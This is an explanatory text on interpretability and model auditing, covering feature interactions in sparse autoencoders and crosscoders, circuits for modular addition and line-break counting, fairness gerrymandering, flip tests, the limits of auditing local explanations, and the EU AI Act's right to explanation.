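A neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to study learned features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity of one layer as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. A crosscoder does the same for several layers, using one shared dictionary. Both methods reconstruct activity by addition, but the features can interact when the network passes the sum through nonlinear functions.

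*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this at the neurons of the MLP blocks. Each active feature $j$ contributes some amount $c_{jk}$ to the input of neuron $k$. The feature with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one, and the interaction of any other feature with it is, up to a constant,

$$I_k(j)=\lVert w_k\rVert\,|c_{jk}|,$$

where $w_k$ is the vector of weights from the neuron to the rest of the network. The formula comes from an attempt to prove limits on a model's error by following one feature at a time. The other features' contributions are what such a proof would ignore.

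The measure is an upper bound on the interaction, so it can overstate it. The ReLU function returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron, the output is 5, the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still counts the 2. If they contribute −4 and 3, the output is 0, whereas the second feature alone would have produced 3. In this case the features do interact, and the measure counts 3.

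In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions when training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. In the model's second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without one. The dominant feature differs between neurons and between tokens, so the explanation still involves many features. A stronger penalty halved the full reconstruction's performance in that layer. The penalty therefore produces a less interactive description of the same network, but beyond some point it does so by omitting part of what the network computes.

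Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, take the opposite approach and build interactions into the description. Their autoencoder finds features $z_i$ in the usual way but reconstructs the activity with products of features as well:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i a_iz_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}z_iz_j+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}g_{ijk}z_iz_jz_k.$$

One example is "Starbucks". A sum of "star" and "coffee" features cannot distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee, while a product term can add a component that is present only when the two combine. There are far too many pairs and triples to learn a separate vector for each, so the products share a small number of directions, often 64. On GPT-2 small, the product terms add 3% to the number of parameters.

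Across four language models, the features predicted labelled properties of texts about 8% better than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The weights of the pair terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often two features occurred together, so the terms were not just recording common pairs. In ordinary autoencoders, the covariance between features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

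But the reconstruction error was only comparable to that of the ordinary autoencoders, which can give "Starbucks" its own feature. So whether the word involves an interaction depends on the dictionary, much as the number of terms in a rule depends on whether one writes it with ANDs or parities. The products also stop at order three. They describe activity at one point in the network, not how later layers use it.

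### Adding numbers on a circle

For some rules, researchers have found an internal representation that makes the joint dependence on the inputs simple. The best-known early case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition with 113 as the divisor.

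Input scores reveal very little about a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. If the output is the probability of the correct answer and a masked number is averaged over all 113 possible values, knowing only one number leaves the probability at 1/113. SHAP therefore gives each number half of the remaining 112/113, or about 0.496. These scores are the same for all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and a network that subtracted the numbers would get them too.

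Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights and activity instead and found three steps. First, the network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which place it on a circle, for about five different frequencies $w$. Each frequency is a whole multiple of $2\pi/113$, so going past 113 returns to the start of the circle. Next, the attention and MLP layers multiply these values to obtain the position of the sum, using identities such as

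$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score built from $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. At the lowest frequency, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, so several frequencies are needed to make the correct one stand out. The researchers tested this account by removing individual frequencies from the network's computation. Removing the key frequencies ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm.

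The products in the identity are interactions between the two inputs. A table of these interactions would have thousands of entries, but when the inputs are represented as angles on a circle, the interactions amount to adding the two angles.

### Counting characters in a line

The 2023 network was tiny and performed only one task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a comparable mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When a text has lines of limited width, the model has to predict where each line breaks. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must determine how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. On texts wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

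The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through a six-dimensional subspace of its internal activity. This subspace captures 95% of the variation in average activity across counts. Ten learned features mark overlapping stretches of the curve. If the counts lay along a straight line instead, either high counts would need enormous activity or neighbouring counts would be poorly separated.

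The model combines the outputs of several attention heads to count the characters since the last line break. Five heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the break, at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of their outputs predicts the count with an R squared of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads across the first two layers.

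Other heads compare the character count with the line width. They rotate the curve representing one against the curve representing the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One such head responds almost identically when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish these cases, so scoring each head separately would miss the reason for having more than one.

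In the last step, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, a boundary in just three dimensions separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account in three ways:

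- They removed the six-dimensional count from an early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They compared it with removing random directions of the same number.
- They changed the count directly. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the activity for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.
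- They predicted an error. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

Such tests are necessary because a convincing picture is weak evidence by itself. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The comparison with random directions tests against one such alternative. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* provides some support from other models.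 It reports features in open models that respond to particular ranges of positions on the same task, though automatically generated labels for the features often miss their role in counting.

Unlike modular addition, the line-break rule is a threshold rule. The model breaks the line if the character count plus the length of the next word exceeds the line width. Input scores could therefore reflect parts of the rule, such as a long word making a break more likely. But they would not show that the model counts characters, and the next word, which helps determine whether the line breaks, is not among the inputs.

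### What an attribution graph leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another and on the output. In the prompt with the 42-character line, the graph connected features for the current position and the previous line's width to features for approaching the limit. Those features and the ones for the planned word "aluminum" together led to the prediction of a line break. An earlier attempt to find the mechanism by patching and probing without the graph had made little progress because the researchers did not yet know which quantities to look for.

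An attribution graph describes one prompt and omits features that are inactive on it. For an XOR gate with only A active, the graph would show A's effect and omit B. Recovering the gate would require graphs for several combinations of A and B, just as recovering a rule over inputs requires several masked runs.

Anthropic's 2025 method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. This makes the effects between features additive and easy to trace, but it leaves out why a head attended where it did. That matters in the line-break task because the model compares count and width by choosing where to attend. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added an analysis that attributes attention to pairs of features, one at the position a head attends from and one at the position it attends to. It pointed to a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and another for a current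 count of 35 to 50.

Even a correct graph can be needlessly complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". In their case, the features split one smooth curve into many pieces with many interactions between them, and recognising the curve made the explanation much shorter. They had no general procedure for finding such curves, and the approach took researchers a lot of time even for a quantity as simple as a count.

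### How much of a model researchers can explain

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) describes a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers have to look inside the model for steps that are missing from the text.

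A year earlier, the Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda had made a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable progress, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes. Both statements concern research priorities and don't prove that a full account is impossible, but they come from groups that have worked towards one for a long time.

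Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes much of the apparent confusion in earlier networks to fixable design problems. In the last layer of one well-studied image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary design changes, 99% to 100% were. If this holds for language models, researchers could look for gates among the neurons without first training a dictionary of features. They would still have to test neurons in combination, because understanding two neurons individually doesn't show whether they feed an AND, an OR or an XOR.

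## What an audit can and cannot learn from attributions

Many auditors can't study a model's attention heads and neurons because they don't have access to its internals. A regulator may be able to choose inputs and run a model on them, while a group of rejected applicants sees only the decisions and the explanations sent with them. An auditor may want to find out whether the model uses a certain input, such as an applicant's sex, or what rule it follows. If the provider supplies explanations, the auditor may also need to know whether they are true.

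### What a non-zero score proves

A non-zero per-input score can show that a model uses an input, but a zero score does not rule it out. If a model ignores an input, and the analyst replaces masked inputs with fixed reference values or draws them independently of the kept ones, then adding the ignored input never changes the value function. Its exact Shapley value is therefore zero for every example, so a single non-zero value proves that the model uses the input somewhere. Integrated Gradients allows the same inference. Conditional averages do not, because they can credit an input that the model ignores. An estimated score may also differ from zero through sampling error alone.

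An auditor cannot draw any conclusion from a score of zero, as the XOR examples showed, and cannot tell from a non-zero score what would happen if the input changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues studied this both in theory and on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effect with what a reader would infer from the scores. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks had learned simple functions there, but no method was reliable on images.

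Scores are less helpful for finding the rule, since many rules can produce the same scores. They are also hard to verify. An auditor can use completeness to check the scores' total, but a correct total doesn't confirm any single score.

### Fair to each group, unfair at every intersection

Suppose a lender's model approves women under 45 and men aged 45 or over, and refuses everyone else. This is an XOR of sex and age group. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex are under 45. With masked inputs averaged over all applicants, the results are:

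| Applicants | Approval rate | Average SHAP value for sex | Decisions reversed by changing only the recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Men | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Under 45 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 45 or over | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Women under 45 | 100% | 1/4 | 100% |
| Men under 45 | 0% | −1/4 | 100% |
| Women 45 or over | 0% | −1/4 | 100% |
| Men 45 or over | 100% | 1/4 | 100% |

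An auditor who compares women with men, or younger applicants with older ones, finds identical approval rates even though the model rejects some combinations of sex and age. Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Average SHAP values also miss it, because positive and negative scores cancel within each group. Averaging the magnitudes instead gives 1/4 for sex and 1/4 for age, which shows that the model uses both but not which applicants are rejected, since reversing every decision would leave the magnitudes unchanged.

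The flip test detects the dependence immediately, because changing any applicant's recorded sex reverses the decision, and changing the age group as well restores it. Four runs, one for each combination of sex and age group, show how the decision for that applicant depends on the two attributes together.

The equal approval rates depend on the even split. If only a fifth of each sex were 45 or over, the model would approve 80% of women and 20% of men, and comparing approval rates by sex would expose the problem. Less extreme versions of the problem occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fair often satisfied fairness constraints for single groups but substantially violated them for intersections of those groups.

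An auditor cannot run a flip test on the applicant's sex if the model never receives it but infers it from occupation or shopping habits, because there is no entry to change. The auditor then has to compare outcomes between subgroups.

### Searching the subgroups

Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups if every attribute is specified, and 59,048 if some may be left open. Many of these groups will be too small for a reliable approval rate, so Kearns and colleagues weight the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's size. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and its approval rate differs from the overall rate by $\beta$, its unfairness is $\alpha|\beta|$.

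Finding an unfair group is closely related to predicting the model's decisions. Suppose the model approves half of all applicants, and the group's approval rate is $1/2+\beta$. Guessing "approved" for members of the group and "refused" for everyone else is then correct with probability

$$\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta .$$

For women under 45 in the example, $\alpha=1/4$ and $\beta=1/2$, so the guess is right three quarters of the time and wrong only for men aged 45 or over. Membership of a group defined by a single attribute predicts the decision no better than chance.

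Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfair group is computationally equivalent to a standard problem called weak agnostic learning. In this problem, a learner must find a rule that beats chance whenever a given class contains a sufficiently good rule, even if no rule in the class fits the labelled data perfectly. This is hard in the worst case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, note that no efficient algorithm is known for the general problem, although efficient learning methods exist for groups defined by a weighted sum and a threshold if the data follow a Gaussian distribution. In practice, auditors can search with ordinary machine-learning methods, but these aren't guaranteed to find an unfair group when one exists.

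Weighting unfairness by group size can also hide a high-order parity. Suppose approval depends on the parity of five balanced, independent attributes. Every group defined by fixing fewer than five of them has an approval rate of 50%. Each of the 32 full intersections has a rate of 0% or 100% but contains only 1/32 of the population, so its unfairness is 1/64, or about 0.016. An auditor who tolerates 0.02 would pass the model, even though changing any one attribute would reverse every decision. The audit would catch the parity only if the groups it examined included combinations such as "an odd number of the five attributes is present", whose unfairness is 1/4.

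### Rules that flip tests can miss

Parity is the hardest rule for averages and the easiest for flip tests, because a flip changes the answer whatever the other inputs are. Under other rules, a flip may change the answer only in rare settings of the other inputs. For a given input among 20, the chance of finding such a setting at random is:

| Rule on 20 on/off inputs | Settings of the other 19 in which the flip changes the answer | Random settings needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
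|---|---|---|
| Parity | all | 1 |
| Majority (11 or more on) | 18% | 16 |
| Exactly one on | 1 in 26,214 | about 79,000 |
| All on (AND) | 1 in 524,288 | about 1.6 million |

In an AND of $k$ conditions, flipping one condition changes the answer only if the other $k-1$ hold, which happens in one of $2^{k-1}$ random settings. But with 20 conditions, at an input where all of them hold, turning off any one changes the answer, so 21 runs are enough to identify them all. At that input, SHAP with a uniform reference also correctly marks all 20 as relevant, giving each a score of about 0.05. Equal scores don't identify the rule, however, because a parity of the same inputs would also score them all equally, at 0.025 in magnitude.

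The hard part is therefore finding such an input. If the auditor has a list of the conditions and knows the dangerous setting of each, one run with every condition at that setting is enough. If the auditor doesn't know the dangerous settings, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations and each unsuccessful run eliminates only one, so no choice of inputs can guarantee success in fewer than 1,048,575 runs.

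A language model can fail in this way. For example, a customer-service assistant might quote the wrong refund period only when the customer writes in Portuguese, paid with a gift card and ordered during a sale. If each condition independently holds in one conversation out of 20, all three hold in one out of 8,000. A random sample of 500 conversations has a 6% chance of including such a case.

Attributions computed on the other conversations can't make up for this. Replacing words with a placeholder can remove a condition from a prompt but never add one. If the original prompt doesn't mention a gift card, none of its masked versions will either, so no score or interaction index computed from those versions can reveal the failure. Diagrams of a model's internal computation on a single prompt are similarly limited, because they omit features that are inactive on that prompt.

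Once somebody reports a failing conversation, the auditor can rewrite it without the gift card, then in English, then with a different order date, and see which changes remove the error. If the auditor doesn't know which words matter, an interaction search can find candidates to change. If the model's answers vary at random, the auditor should run each version several times, because a single correct answer could be due to chance rather than the change.

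These tests cover only the conditions that the auditor thought of or that the failing prompt contains. Passing them is evidence about the combinations tested. If the auditor varied the conditions two at a time, passing is little evidence about a failure that needs four.

### Direct tests for inputs with many values

An on/off input has only one alternative value, so one extra run of the model shows whether changing it alters the output at a given example. For inputs with many possible values, such as income or the brightness of a pixel, Bilodeau and colleagues propose a test of whether the output responds to changes of up to $\delta$. The auditor draws $n$ random values from that range, runs the model on each with the other inputs fixed, and concludes that the model is sensitive if the output changes in any run.

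The guarantee depends on a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at some point well inside the range, it can't return to its original value within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random run therefore has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing where a change is visible, which gives

$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

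The procedure never reports sensitivity when the output is constant, and it misses real effects less often as $n$ grows. The informal summary counts only changes above $\varepsilon$, but the formula also counts smaller ones.

With $L=1$, an effect of 1% and changes of up to 5%, each run has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may vary together, such as ten pixels that could contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. This agrees with a chance of $0.4^{10}$ per run, or about one in 9,500. By the same calculation, 20 inputs would take over 200 million runs. This exponential growth is nearly the best possible when the auditor knows nothing about the model except $L$.

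Testing the ten inputs one at a time would take only 50 runs; the extra runs are needed to allow for joint effects. Auditors also seldom know $L$ for a large network. Without it they can still run the procedure, and any change they see is conclusive, but they can't say how likely they are to have missed one.

### Whether the supplied explanation is true

The provider of a model usually also controls its explanations, and researchers have shown that explanations can be designed to mislead. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an outsider must see to detect inaccurate explanations.

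In this framework, an explanation of a decision on $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model within that region. One such explanation is "the model approves applicants who earn over €40,000 and have no missed payments". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for acceptable local loss and has to estimate the share of all explanations whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. The auditor can't choose which cases to examine and sees only a random sample of $n$ cases with their decisions and explanations.

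The number of cases required depends mainly on the size of the regions. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of the population that any region contains, and $\varepsilon$ the larger of two error tolerances, for the threshold and for the final estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations on which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if

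$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the required number of cases thus grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The bound holds even if every explanation is as simple as the one about income and missed payments.

They also give a method that succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

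cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the two tolerances. It divides the cases into two sets and checks the explanations in one against the decisions in the other. This works only if other people fall into the same region. A region that covers 1% of applicants will contain about ten out of 1,000 cases, but one that covers a billionth will almost certainly contain no second case in a sample of a million.

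Small regions are common when there are many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that fraction is about one case in 1.2 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect gradient explanations and LIME to have the same problem on images. Anchors looks for large regions, so its explanations can be checked on tables with few columns.

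Joint dependence also makes regions small. On a parity, a rule without exceptions has to fix every input, so with 20 balanced on/off inputs its region contains one person in 1,048,576. The lower bound requires at least one continuous input, but an auditor of this parity would face the same shortage of comparable cases. A refusal is much easier to check with an AND of 20 conditions, because one unmet condition is enough to explain it, and the region where that condition is unmet contains half the population.

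SHAP is outside this framework because its scores come with neither a region nor a simple rule. A score of 0.3 for income implies nothing about any other applicant's decision, so no other decision can contradict it. An auditor who can run the model and knows the reference can recompute the score, but this only confirms the calculation, not what a reader infers from it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs more access. The conclusion rests on a worst case, and some providers' explanations may cover regions large enough to check. It also depends heavily on the auditor being unable to choose inputs. If an explanation is wrong for a tenth of its region, an auditor who can generate realistic inputs inside the region and run the model on 100 of them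 has only about a one in 38,000 chance of missing every error, however small the region is.

An explanation that passes an audit may still be of little use. If the region contains only one applicant, the statement "the model refuses everyone in this region" is true but uninformative. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

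### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a legal right to an explanation of some decisions. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry, sets out the scope of this right. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making process and of the main elements of the decision. According to a recital of the Act, the explanation should give people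 a basis for exercising their rights.

The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 86 would probably not cover the held card payment from the introduction, though it would cover a refused loan.

It is now less clear when the right takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its remaining provisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in the work of national authorities. The amendment postpones the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The provisions it did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

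Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. So it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations of complex models, in their current form, would be appropriate under the Act, because such explanations are uninformative unless the developer adds further information. They acknowledge that legal scholars still disagree about how to interpret the relevant laws.

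The wording allows a less demanding reading, in which a person who asks for the main elements of a decision need not be given a description of the whole function. For example, the woman of 45 or over whom the lender refused could not work out the rule from SHAP values of −1/4 for sex and −1/4 for age, but she would learn from them that the model used both attributes. That may be all she needs to bring a discrimination complaint.

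This defence depends on the reference. If the lender compares her with a man under 45, whom the model also refuses, both of her scores are zero. The calculation is correct, but it would lead her to believe that neither attribute mattered. The lender can avoid this problem by running the model twice, once with only her sex changed and once with only her age changed to under 45, and telling her what the model would have decided in each case.

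### Choosing a method

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, just over half of the respondents had chosen an explanation method because it was easy to implement and 47% because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research. Only 8.8% wanted explanations for regulatory compliance. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the purpose should come first, since it determines what an explanation has to guarantee. For the questions in this section, the choice looks like this:

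| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing this input alter this decision? | Flip test, or several runs if the input has many values | Covers one example |
| Does the model use this input anywhere? | Flip tests at many examples, or exact SHAP values | Can prove use but seldom absence |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Outcome rates for intersections as well as single groups | Small groups and a hard search |
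| Which conditions caused a known failure? | Removing conditions singly and together | Depends on the list of candidates |
| Is there a failure nobody has seen? | Tests designed around suspected combinations | No guarantee if the combination is unknown |
| Is the supplied explanation accurate? | Runs on inputs chosen inside its region | Needs access and a stated region |

Per-input scores are adequate when the model, or the part being examined, is a sum. For example, some lenders use scorecards that award points for each answer and add them up. SHAP returns the points for each answer relative to the average applicant, so the reader can correctly work out how a different answer would change the total. The explanation should concern the total, with the cut-off for approval stated separately. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes to a continuous input. Bilodeau and colleagues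 prove that, if the gradient exists, a test based on it can identify sensitivity to such changes without error.

Scores can also save work when an auditor follows them up with further tests. An auditor who has a failing input and hundreds of possible causes can test the highest-scoring ones first. An unexpected non-zero score for a hospital's watermark on an X-ray is a good reason to remove the watermark and run the model again.

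An auditor can test whether a model is close enough to a sum around a given example by changing two inputs together and comparing the effect with the total of their separate effects. For 20 on/off inputs, changing each input alone and each pair together takes 211 runs, including the original. With these runs, an auditor would detect a parity at any example but would miss an AND of 20 conditions wherever fewer than 18 of them hold.
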